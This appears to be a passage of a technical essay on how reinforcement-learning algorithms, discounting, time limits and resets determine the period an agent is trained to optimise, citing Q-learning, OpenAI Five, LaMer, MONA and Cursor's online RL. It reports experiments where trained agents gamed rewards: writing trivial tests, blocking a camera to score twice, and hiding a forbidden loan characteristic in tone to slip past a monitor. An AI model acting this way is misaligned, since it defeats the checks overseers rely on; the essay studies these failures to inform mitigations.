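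Most runs lasted 3,000 days. When Krueger and colleagues extended the experiment to 50,000 days, the cooperation persisted, though they note that they have not proved it would last forever. The start was chosen to produce the failure, so we can't infer much about how common the problem is in practice from its appearance in a third of runs. But the result shows that setting γ to 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

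The result's implications for the length of the incentivized episode are less clear. As with REINFORCE, Monday's decision to cooperate gets no direct credit for raising Tuesday's reward. But if the agent cooperates on both days, Tuesday's higher reward is credited to Tuesday's cooperation and goes into the average for cooperating, which guides every later choice. Carlsmith counts this as an incentive to optimise across episodes and calls such incentives "quite counterintuitive". His causal test doesn't fit this case well, because it concerns the consequences of a single action, while the training pressure here acts on a habit.

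### Stable behaviour and optimal behaviour

Research on prediction gives a more general account of why a myopic algorithm ends up defecting. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict, as when a forecast that a bank will fail affects whether it does. The usual response is to retrain the model on new data whenever it stops fitting.

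Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model that might result. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use generates, taking those data as fixed, so retraining would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own use generates. Finding an optimal model requires accounting for how changing the model would change the data, which ordinary retraining does not do.

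They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For example, the coin might land heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, with the true chance rising 2 percentage points for every 10 the forecast rises. A forecaster who starts by announcing 70% finds that heads come up 74% of the time. Announcing 74% raises the rate to 74.8%, and further retraining leads to the stable point of 75%, where the forecast matches the true chance.

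The optimal forecast is about 83%. Heads then come up only about 77% of the time, so the forecast is too high, but the coin has become more predictable. The expected squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point. If the forecaster started at 83% and retrained on the results, the next forecast would be 77%, and the one after that would be even closer to 75%. Retraining moves away from the forecast with the lowest error because it doesn't take into account that a forecast can make the coin easier to predict.

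Krueger and colleagues built a similar trade-off into a second test, in which a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best prediction for the present round is zero for both. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. A plain learner, trained by gradient descent on each round's error, passed this test too.

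In the game of cooperating and defecting, defection is the stable choice. It is the best response whether the agent cooperated or defected the day before, so an agent retrained on either kind of day would keep defecting. An agent that cooperates with a fixed probability p earns a long-run average reward of p/2 − 1/2, so among such agents, always cooperating is optimal and always defecting is worst.

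The two kinds of model are often much closer than this. Perdomo and colleagues prove that they are close if the data respond smoothly to the model and the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. The test game lacks this curvature because expected reward is linear in p. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems with a strongly convex loss in which the only stable model has the highest error of any model, when each is measured on the data that result from using it.

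Retraining may also fail to reach a stable model. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, the standard guarantee that it will reach one requires that the data change little when the model changes and that the loss meet two conditions. The test game does not need this guarantee, because defecting earns more reward that day whatever the agent did the day before. In more complex cases, an algorithm that ignores its effect on later data might never reach a stable model.

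### What learning from past rewards can converge to

The Q-learning result closely parallels Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking it alone, but people who take both tend to find it empty.

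Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study learners in situations like this, where rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In their version of the puzzle, the probability that the opaque box is full equals the agent's own probability of taking one box. Taking one box pays 10 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty, while taking both pays 15 or 5. Adding 1 to each reward in the cooperation game and multiplying by 10 gives the same four payoffs, with cooperating corresponding to taking one box. The only difference is that in the cooperation game yesterday's action, instead of the agent's current policy, determines whether today is a good day, and this matters little while the policy is steady.

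Their real-world example is a self-driving car. In a trial, the car might choose each morning between a careful and a more aggressive driving style, without other drivers knowing which. Careful days would probably look better, because the car has fewer accidents and loses only a little time. But once many such cars are on the road and always drive carefully, other drivers learn to cut in front of them, which makes careful driving slower and less safe than it was in the trial. The value of an action in the trial can therefore differ from the value of a policy of always taking it.

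Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of the Q-learning type settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it uses is the best one available given that the agent has that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's random exploration fades but never stops, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Suppose such a learner settled on taking one box. When it occasionally tried taking both, it would get a reward of 15 instead of 10, so it would change its behaviour. The only ratifiable policy in this problem is to take both, which corresponds to always defecting.

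The cooperative runs in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues are consistent with this, because those agents never settled and kept switching as one average overtook the other. The theorem does not strictly apply to them, since they explored at a constant rate, but it does suggest that Q-learning cannot settle on cooperating while it continues to explore. If exploration stopped early, a learner could keep taking one box forever, because it would never find out that taking both gives more reward.

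Bell and colleagues also ask how a learner might behave in the long run if its policy never converges. They derive conditions under which, as exploration fades, any actions that keep a positive share of the agent's choices must give equal reward when the agent takes them constantly. Always taking one box gives a reward of 10 and always taking two gives 5, so these conditions rule out a lasting mixture such as 86% and 14%. They don't rule out a learner that takes one box on a share of occasions approaching 100% but never entirely stops taking two. Such an agent would look almost fully cooperative even though its policy had not converged.

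Oesterheld's *Doing what has worked well in the past* (2018) explains why averaging past rewards can lead to cooperation. Suppose an agent facing a problem like Newcomb's does whatever was followed by high rewards in similar problems. Oesterheld shows that this amounts to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would be most pleased to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory instead recommends the action with the best effects. Carlsmith likens plain policy gradients to causal decision theory, because they do not reinforce an action for having been taken in good circumstances.

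The two averages in Q-learning estimate the expected reward on a day when the agent cooperates and on a day when it defects, which are the quantities that evidential decision theory compares. Cooperation has the higher expected reward only if today's action is good evidence about yesterday's, which is what a large gap between x and y means. Once the agent follows a fixed policy with independent random choices, today's action is no longer evidence about yesterday's, and defection again has the higher expected reward. A learner can therefore follow a rule that sometimes favours cooperation and still be unable to settle on cooperating.

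The outcome changes if the algorithm assigns values to whole policies. An agent might always cooperate for one month and always defect for the next, and then repeat the policy with the better average. It would average 0 a day from cooperating and −1/2 a day from defecting, so it would choose to cooperate. These averages include every effect that one day has on another within the month, even if each day's reward is recorded separately. Bell and colleagues note that earlier studies usually found that such learners converge to the best policy they consider. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the limits of action values as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and tests an agent built to do this on small Newcomb-like problems.

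None of these theorems covers policy gradients, which Bell and colleagues leave for later work. In the simple game, however, the slope is −1/2, so the average update moves plain REINFORCE towards defection at every probability of cooperating.

### Related tests with language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran the closest language-model experiment. In *MONA*, they compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a myopic method on two-step tasks. In one task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. It earns reward for valid and correct tests, but not for how thoroughly they cover the problem. The tests then help determine the reward for the code, so writing easy tests makes the second step easier.

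Ordinary training credits the tests with the reward that the code later earns. Models trained this way learned to write correct but trivial tests. They earned high training reward but did poorly on high-quality tests they had not seen. The myopic method optimises each step only for its own reward, equivalent to setting γ to 0. To encourage some foresight, an overseer can also reward a step for how useful it seems likely to be later, as long as this judgement doesn't draw on what happens afterwards. Models trained with this method earned less training reward but did much better on the unseen tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds.

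Farquhar and colleagues also prove a result that matches the missing point in the cooperation game. At each step, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control the current and all later states and rewards, while an agent trained by the myopic method has an incentive to control only the current ones. Their analysis concerns the objective that training optimises, so it doesn't exclude an effect like the one in Q-learning, where the objective was myopic but the estimates mixed rewards from different periods. They say that their method removes an incentive but does not guarantee that a model will avoid strategies spanning several steps.

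The programming task also differs from the game because trivial tests can earn full reward in the first step, so the model does not have to give anything up to make the second step easier. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of algorithm decides whether training rewards preparation for a later step, but not whether a model would learn to accept a loss now for a gain later. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) comes closer to such trade-offs, with a simulated purchasing desk that combines customer retention, supplier reliability and working capital. However, its aim is to teach models to take account of delayed effects, not to check whether a supposedly myopic algorithm has taught them to do so by accident.

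If the cooperation game were repeated with a language model, the model might cooperate with its past self from the first day because of what it had learned before the game began, a difficulty that agents with a single parameter do not have. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that signals of similarity can induce language models to cooperate with each other. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to questions about decision theory, including what to do in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. To find out what training in the game rewards, an experimenter would have to track how the rate of cooperation changed during training and compare it with the same model playing without updates.

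## Why the timing of reward does not fix the period

In the cooperation game, each day's reward arrived that same day, but the choice of algorithm still affected whether agents learned to defect. When reward comes at the end of a game or task, the period that training pressures the model to optimise may end earlier or later. Discounting can make the period much shorter than the game. Training can also push a model to prepare for what comes after the end if the algorithm estimates later reward, adds up the rewards from several games, or uses a reward that depends on someone's forecast.

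### Discounting in a long game

Two figures show roughly how far ahead the return reaches for a given discount factor γ. The horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + … The half-life, ln 2/(−ln γ), is the delay after which a reward counts for half as much. With γ at 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps and the half-life is 69. With γ at 0.9997, they are about 3,300 and 2,300 steps. Rewards beyond the horizon still carry about 37% of the total weight, so neither figure marks an end to the period.

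OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had a horizon much shorter than a game. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) call each game an episode. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 steps at the system's rate of 7.5 actions a second. They measured the horizon in playing time and raised it from 60 to 840 seconds during training. In a post about the system, OpenAI described raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during one training run. The table shows the effects of these settings, and the γ in its last row is calculated from the 840-second horizon.

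| γ | Horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward 10 minutes later | Weight of a reward 45 minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | 0.01% | practically zero |
| 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 5 minutes | 26% | 0.2% |
| about 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 49% | 4% |

With γ at 0.998, a plan that gives up 1 point of reward now must bring in more than 8,000 points ten minutes later to be worthwhile. At the 840-second setting, slightly more than 2 points would be enough, even though the game is just as long.

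Berner and colleagues also tested the effect of the horizon directly by taking a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continuing its training with different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate, with diminishing gains, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes). Early in the main training run, the system had tended to take large fights rather than gather resources for later. A short horizon could explain this, but so could the system's much lower skill at that stage.

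Discounting matters most when nearer rewards compete with distant ones. OpenAI Five also earned reward during the game, for example for collecting resources, so a short horizon could favour quick gains over a better chance of winning. If winning were the only reward and every game took equally long, discounting would shrink the returns of all opening moves by the same factor. The move most likely to lead to a win would still have the highest return, so training would still favour it, though the difference in return might be too small to learn from.

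### What happens when time runs out

Many algorithms estimate each state's value, which is the discounted reward expected from that state onwards, and use the estimate in place of rewards that have not yet been observed. This is called bootstrapping, and it lets the algorithm update without waiting for those rewards. At the end of an episode, the correct update depends on whether any value remains.

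Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for stopping an agent after a fixed time. The limit may be part of the task, as when a robot has to travel as far as it can in a minute. Or the task may have no natural end, and the developers may stop it regularly only to give the agent practice from varied starting points. Nothing after the limit has any value in the first case, but in the second, they argue, the algorithm should still count the estimated value of the state in which the agent stopped.

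Suppose that on the last step before the limit, an agent can either take 1 point and end up in a state with a value of 0, or take nothing and end up in a state with an estimated value of 5. With γ at 0.9, the algorithm scores the two choices as follows:

| | Take 1 point | Move to the state valued at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The limit ends the task | 1 | 0 |
| The limit only interrupts the task | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |

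The environment resets immediately afterwards in both cases, so the agent never collects the later reward. It also receives the same points at the same times in both rows. But if the limit only interrupts the task, training pushes the agent to give up a point within the episode to be in a good position after it.

In current software, the difference can depend on one variable. Gym, a widely used library of training environments, used to report the end of an episode with a single signal called "done". According to the Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide*, newer versions report separately whether an episode was "terminated", because the agent completed or failed the task, or "truncated" by an outside limit. The foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains that a truncated episode does not stop in a terminal state, because the task could have continued. An algorithm can therefore use the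 value of the last state to estimate the reward that would have followed. Many programmers have not made this distinction, and the foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* attributes errors in a large amount of tutorial code to missing documentation. Someone who knows the rewards and the time limit may therefore still have to read the update code to find out which period the agent is trained to optimise.

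Pardo and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. The agent lost 1 point for each move and nothing for standing still. Each episode started in a random cell and lasted at most three steps. They trained agents by Q-learning with γ at 0.99. One agent was given the number of steps remaining, and its algorithm treated the three-step limit as the end of the task. It learned to go to the nearest goal if there was enough time and otherwise to stand still.

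Another agent, whose algorithm bootstrapped at the time limit, learned to always head for the goal worth 50, however few steps remained. If it had one step left and stood next to the goal worth 20, it would pass up a net gain of 19 points and lose 1 point moving towards a goal it could not reach before the reset.

An agent with the usual setup behaved differently again. Its algorithm treated the limit as the end, but the agent could not see the remaining time. In cells away from the goals, it found that a move ended the episode about a third of the time. The value it learned for such a cell was therefore

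v = −1 + 2/3 × 0.99 × (value of the best neighbouring cell)

which is what it would have learned with no time limit and a discount factor of 0.66. This agent headed for the nearest goal even when there wasn't enough time to reach it. A limit that the agent cannot see can thus act like heavier discounting. Pardo and colleagues note that REINFORCE avoids this particular error, because it uses complete returns instead of estimates.

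They found similar differences in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When the time limit was part of the task and the robot could see the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, when falling over no longer lost it any reward. When the algorithm bootstrapped at the limit, training in episodes of no more than 300 steps produced a robot that could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target. Over 1,000 steps, the agent trained with bootstrapping at the limit reached far more targets than the standard agent.

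This pressure may not fit the causal definition, which counts a consequence only if it happens before the update and influences it. In the example with the state valued at 5, the environment resets after the agent's choice, so no reward follows. On a strict reading, the incentivized episode therefore ends at the time limit, even though training penalises the agent for ignoring what would come next.

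However, the strict reading, on which estimates of later reward cannot extend the period, has an odd result. One-step Q-learning updates each action from the reward that follows immediately and an estimate of all later reward, so the period would be one step long for every agent trained this way, even one that had learned a long route to a goal. The strict reading would also cap OpenAI Five's period at about 34 seconds of play, because its training data arrived in segments of 256 steps and estimates stood in for later rewards. But the agents improved when Berner and colleagues raised the horizon from three minutes to six or more.

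It therefore seems better to let the causal chain run through an estimate, provided the estimate comes from experience. The algorithm might have learned the value of 5 from other episodes in which the agent earned reward after passing through the same state. Lower rewards in those episodes would have lowered the estimate, and training would have pushed less strongly towards that state. The updates then depend on what usually follows such an action rather than on what happened in this case.

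This reasoning fails if no episode continues from the state where the limit falls. The estimate then depends on the network's starting parameters or on what it has learned about other states, so the resulting pressure may have little to do with any real consequence. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states enough for the agent to explore what lies beyond the limit. The discount factor then determines how far ahead the pressure reaches, and at γ = 0.9 the horizon is ten steps wherever the time limit falls.

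### Adding up reward from several episodes

Designers can also extend the period explicitly by adding later episodes to the return. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) group several episodes of the same task into a trial and train a network to maximise the trial's total discounted reward. The network's memory carries over from one episode to the next but resets at the start of each new trial, so the network can use what it learns in one episode to do better in the next without any change to its parameters.

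In one test, an episode is a single pull of a lever. Each lever gives 1 point with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know. Suppose one lever seems to give a point 60% of the time, and an untried one could have any probability, with an average of 50%. Pulling the untried lever then gives 0.1 points less on average. But it may turn out to be much better, and the agent would then benefit on every later pull. Training on the reward from the whole trial can therefore encourage this experiment, which training on the reward from each pull alone would discourage.

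Duan and colleagues compared their network with a greedy rule that always pulls the lever with the highest estimated probability of paying. The rule starts from correct assumptions about how the probabilities vary, so no other policy does better on the next pull alone. With 10 levers and 500 pulls, the greedy rule averaged 395 points, the network 432.5 and random choices 249. Training used a discount factor of 0.99, so even here the period was shorter than the nominal unit. At the first pull, a payout on the last pull counted less than 1% as much as an immediate one.

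They also trained an agent to find a target in a maze. The agent had two episodes in each maze, with the target in the same place, and lost 0.04 points for each step. Successful searches took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and results varied greatly between runs. When the agent continued for three more episodes than it had trained on, its paths grew slightly longer again, to 43 or 44 steps. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this objective has no explicit term for exploration. The agent learns to explore because exploring increases its reward over the whole trial.

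LaMer, the method that Jiang and colleagues used to train language models, applies the same idea to up to three attempts at a task. To see when it would pay to explore, consider just two attempts, the second of which takes place only if the first fails. A cautious strategy succeeds half the time on each. An exploratory one succeeds on the first attempt only 30% of the time but, if it fails, has learned enough to succeed on the second 90% of the time. With a discount of d between attempts, the expected returns are

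- cautious: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × d = 0.5 + 0.25d
- exploratory: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 × d = 0.3 + 0.63d

Exploring has the higher return if d is above about 0.53. At LaMer's setting of 0.6, it would return 0.678, compared with 0.65 for the alternative. Under ordinary training, where d is 0, its return would be much lower than the alternative's. The reward for success comes at the end of each attempt, whatever the value of d.

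The results for LaMer broadly fit this account. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with LaMer and with ordinary training that uses the same underlying algorithm.

| | Ordinary, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Web shop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

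On MineSweeper and the web shop, models trained with LaMer did worse on the first attempt than models given ordinary training, but much better within three attempts. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the LaMer models learned to explore early. Those models also had less practice at succeeding on the first attempt, which may be another factor. Both methods used 24 attempts per task for each update, but all 24 were first attempts in ordinary training, compared with at most eight in LaMer.

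The best discount also depended on the task. Jiang and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 0.9. An intermediate value such as 0.6 worked best for Sokoban and the web shop, while MineSweeper benefited from a higher one, such as 0.9. The reflection that the model writes after a failed attempt is the clearest case of credit from a later attempt, because it gets no reward from the failed attempt and training reinforces it according to the reward from the next one.

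In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for their total number of successes across three episodes, without discounting between episodes. They note that this objective may lead a model to give up reward in early episodes to learn about the task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested it on two it had not seen. By the third episode it solved 55% of mazes, compared with 45% after training on single episodes and 22% before either kind of training. On the code-breaking game Mastermind, the figures were 59%, 21% and 27%, in the same order.

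However, some of the exploration did not depend on the longer period. After failing a maze once, the model trained on three episodes visited an average of 4.69 new locations in its second attempt. The model trained on single episodes visited 4.11, and the original model visited 1.64.

A reward may also depend on the results of earlier episodes. *MAGE* (2026) rewards each episode for its improvement on the one before. With two episodes that score R₁ and R₂ and a discount of d between them, the return from the start, leaving aside discounting within each episode, is

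R₁ + d(R₂ − R₁) = (1 − d)R₁ + dR₂

If d is 0.6, the second episode's score has a weight of 0.6 and the first episode's score has a weight of 0.4. A high score in the first episode leaves less room for improvement in the second, so training puts more emphasis on the later score. This emphasis would not be obvious from each episode ending with its own reward. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) extends cross-episode training to agents that search for information, with each search building on earlier attempts and the agent's reflections on them.

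### Reward that rests on a forecast

Developers might reward a model today for actions that seem likely to raise a company's profit years later. This immediate reward encourages the model to produce results far in the future. The causal definition does not count later effects that a supervisor only predicts. In a footnote, Carlsmith considers the hardest case for excluding them, a supervisor who predicts perfectly.

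With a perfect forecast, the developers would make the same updates whether they waited for the results or relied on the forecast. Carlsmith accepts that if the incentivized episode extends to the results when the developers wait, it plausibly does so when they rely on a perfect forecast too. Even a good but imperfect forecast makes the update sensitive, in a sense, to events that have not happened yet.

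Carlsmith leaves forecasts out when determining the length of the incentivized episode, although with perfect prediction, information would in effect be "traveling back in time", which raises philosophical problems. Leaving them out means that two training processes could produce exactly the same model and still have incentivized episodes of different lengths. Carlsmith mentions forecasts as one way developers might train a model to optimise over long periods while keeping the incentivized episode fairly short.

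A real supervisor's forecast can push a model towards the future only as the supervisor imagines it. MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues tested on programming tasks, uses this limitation. It trains the agent to choose each action to maximise the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which is an estimate of the action's later usefulness. This closely resembles bootstrapping, which adds a discounted value estimate to the immediate reward. If an overseer gave 4.5 points of approval for moving to the state valued at 5 in the earlier example, the agent would be under the same pressure to give up its point.

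The two estimates come from different sources, though. An algorithm learns a value estimate from the rewards agents later received, so it passes credit back to any strategy that earned reward, even one the developers would reject if they understood it. Under MONA, an early step gets extra credit only if the overseer thinks it will be useful. Farquhar and colleagues hope this will keep some foresight in the model without encouraging long plans that nobody understands.

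One experiment varied the length of the period in the same environment. An agent on a grid earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The intended solution uses one block, but if the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can get both blocks into the hole and collect the reward twice. Blocking the camera takes extra steps and earns nothing immediately, so the agent has to accept a small loss for a later gain, which the programming task did not require.

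When training optimised only one step at a time, with accurate approval from the overseer, the agent pushed in one block as intended. As Farquhar and colleagues increased the number of steps over which training optimised, the agent became more likely to block the camera. They also added random errors to the overseer's approval. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer period to solve the task at all, but there was still a period long enough for the agent to solve the task and too short to teach it to block the camera.

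Farquhar and colleagues used a further task to test what happens when approval depends on real outcomes. A language model has to summarise a loan application without mentioning a personal characteristic that should not affect the decision, then accept or reject the application from the summary alone. They built the data so that using the characteristic would improve the model's score. Ordinary training taught the model to convey the characteristic through the tone of its summaries, without triggering a monitor that checked for mentions of it. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this, and it scored about as well as it could without the information.

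In a variant of this experiment, a separate model with fixed parameters read the summary and made a decision, and approval depended on the quality of that decision rather than on a judgement of the summary itself. Training still optimised only one step, but the summaries began to convey the characteristic again, because this helped the fixed model score well.

Carlsmith's distinction between forecasts and outcomes applies here. When a rater judges only the summary, the later decision itself does not affect the update. In the variant, the decision is made before the update and counts towards the reward for the summary that led to it, so the incentivized episode includes the decision even though the optimisation covers a single step. Setting γ to 0 therefore doesn't make the period short if the reward for a step already includes its later results.

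Approval based on forecasts still gives the model an incentive to make its actions look promising to the overseer, whether or not they are. The model may also miss good strategies that the overseer does not recognise. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have difficulty learning a famous move that the Go program AlphaGo played and experts at first took for a mistake. They wrote in 2025 that the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and proposed it for future systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate reliably.

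## What resets leave behind, and links between episodes that go unnoticed

Developers usually reset the environment between episodes so that what the agent did in one doesn't affect the next. They set up a game board again, move a robot's arm back to its starting position, or delete the agent's virtual computer and start a new one. In the game where an agent can take 1 point or give 10 to the next day's agent, a complete reset overnight would delete the gift.

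If the reset is complete, it doesn't matter how far ahead the algorithm counts reward. The table shows how much better or worse it is to give than to take on Monday, depending on the reset and on whether the algorithm credits Monday's action with Tuesday's reward.

| | Algorithm counts Monday's reward only | Algorithm also counts Tuesday's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reset deletes the gift | −1 | −1 |
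| Reset leaves the gift | −1 | +9 |

Training favours giving only if the gift survives and the algorithm counts it. With a policy gradient, developers could therefore prevent this pressure either by resetting completely or by choosing an algorithm that stops counting at the end of the day. They can check the algorithm by reading its code, but to check the reset they would have to know every way one episode could affect another.

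### What can survive a reset

Formally, a reset draws a new starting state from a fixed distribution. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) points out that standard reinforcement learning assumes developers can do this whenever they like. Typical training runs do it thousands or millions of times, and the paper puts the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, or a few seconds to a few minutes of activity.

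For a chess program the assumption is safe, because the board is the program's whole world. In other settings, developers restore only the parts of the world that they thought to include in the state. The reset is complete if the next episode would have gone the same way on average whatever the agent had done in this one, supposing that its parameters stayed the same. Several things can make this false:

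| What may remain | How it could affect a later episode |
|---|---|
| Files and accounts | An agent finds a program that an earlier run saved on a shared server |
| Stored notes | An agent reads advice that it wrote down in an earlier conversation |
| Users | People who got poor answers last week bring easier questions this week |
| The grader | A human rater gets used to a certain style, or developers retrain an automatic grader on earlier outputs |
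| Other learning agents | An opponent has adapted to the agent's earlier play |
| Training data | Developers use this month's transcripts to train next month's model |

Other learning agents can link episodes in a way that is easy to miss, because the rules of the game stay the same. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) analyses an agent whose partners keep their policies fixed during each episode and update them afterwards. The agent faces what amounts to an ordinary environment within each episode, but that environment changes in the next one, even if the agent itself has stopped learning. In a simple corridor task that Malenfant could solve exactly, how long a successful pattern of behaviour stayed reliable was inversely proportional to the partners' learning rate, so it lasted about twice as long when they learned half as fast.

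If the partners learn from their games with the agent, the agent can also influence how they play later. Suppose an agent refuses low offers in a bargaining game and gets no reward from those rounds. After a hundred games, its partner might have learned to offer more. But an algorithm that credits each refusal only with reward from the same game would count the refusal as a loss, and would credit the reward from the better offers to whatever the agent did when it received them.

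### Robots that nobody resets

Some researchers have removed resets because a household robot would otherwise need a person to put everything back after each attempt. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev et al., 2020) compared agents that returned to a starting state after each task or time limit with agents that learned over a single long "lifetime". In one simulated task, the agent has to pick up an axe and catch a deer. Without resets, agents often got stuck in corners of the map or in areas with no resources, and learned less.

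In a variant of the hunting task, some deer walk towards the agent and are easy to catch. Once the agent has eaten these, only deer that run away are left. If the designers called each hunt an episode, success in early episodes would make later ones harder. Co-Reyes and colleagues also found that learning without resets went better when the environment changed more by itself, for instance when the deer moved at random more often. They compare this to a soft reset, since the agent meets varied situations without anyone arranging them. Random change may also weaken links between episodes by erasing traces of the agent's actions, though it doesn't replace the deer the agent has eaten.

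A robot that practises closing a door needs the door to be open again before each new attempt. Sharma and colleagues trained simulated robots on this and other tasks, with resets only once every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. A standard algorithm kept the door closed for about 37% of its training steps, but its final policy scored zero when they tested it from the usual starting position. A robot trained both to do the task and to undo it closed the door every time in the final test, although it earned slightly less reward per step during training than the robot trained with the standard algorithm.

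Sharma and colleagues explain that the standard algorithm gives the agent an incentive to reach the goal and stay there. Once the door is closed, every further step earns reward, so the agent would give up reward by opening it to practise again. Frequent resets largely remove this conflict because someone else opens the door.

Damage can also outlast the attempt that caused it. Sharma and colleagues mention a robot arm that pushes an object out of its own reach. If each attempt lasted 1,000 steps and a person put the object back only every 100,000 steps, an early push could spoil almost a hundred later attempts. Whether training discouraged the push in proportion to the damage would depend on how many of those attempts the algorithm counted against the push.

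The learning algorithm can also create an episode boundary without a reset. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run, and varied the interval between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Longer intervals made learning much worse, although in theory the interval should not matter, because the cheetah can run forever on an endless plane. The researchers attributed this to the long chain of bootstrapped estimates. They changed the update so that at every thousandth step it counted only the immediate reward, as if the episode had ended there. This largely solved the problem without interrupting the cheetah's run.

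These boundaries have a similar effect to slightly heavier discounting, as does a time limit that the agent cannot see. With γ at 0.99, they would shorten the horizon from 100 steps to about 91. The same change did not help a simulated fish that had to swim to a target, because the fish also had to get away from the target before it could practise reaching it again.

### Users who come back

Companies that train models on real customers cannot reset them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained at least two models in this way. The first, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of its reward, which is 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the user accepts with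 probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should show a suggestion when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, which needs data from the current version of the model. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update took the company 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often.

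Both the code and the programmer carry over from one suggestion to the next. An accepted edit becomes part of the file that the model sees a minute later, and a programmer who has rejected several bad suggestions may stop reading them carefully. Suppose a suggestion has a 30% chance of acceptance, but showing it annoys the programmer enough to lower the chance of acceptance by 1 percentage point for each of the next 100 suggestions. Showing it gains 0.05 points on average but loses a full point later. Under the simplified reward, the update would still make the model more likely to show it, because the lost point would count against the later suggestions. Training therefore puts no pressure on the model to protect the programmer's patience.

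Jackson and colleagues say that the real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code and showing more suggestions. A suggestion may therefore get credit for what it makes possible next, in which case the incentivized episode is longer than one suggestion. They don't give the reward formula, which would show how long the episode is.

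Cursor's other model, Composer, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (the units of text that language models process) from conversations with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and tests the result before release. It also compares versions on users, and choosing between them can create pressure that the updates do not.

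Users usually respond within an hour of an edit, so the updates can reflect the user's reaction after the model has finished writing it. A designer who called each reply an episode would probably underestimate the period that training pressures the model to optimise. But if nobody notices a fault in an edit for a month, Cursor will by then be training a much later version on new conversations, and the user's complaint will probably count against that version's replies, if it counts at all. Jackson and colleagues try to use only, or almost only, data from the version they are updating, which limits how late a response can arrive and still count for or against the edit that prompted it.

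The period may lengthen as tasks get longer. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback will then apply to a complete piece of work. If the algorithm credits all the actions that led to the result, an early decision will get credit for consequences several hours later, even though the discount factor hasn't changed.

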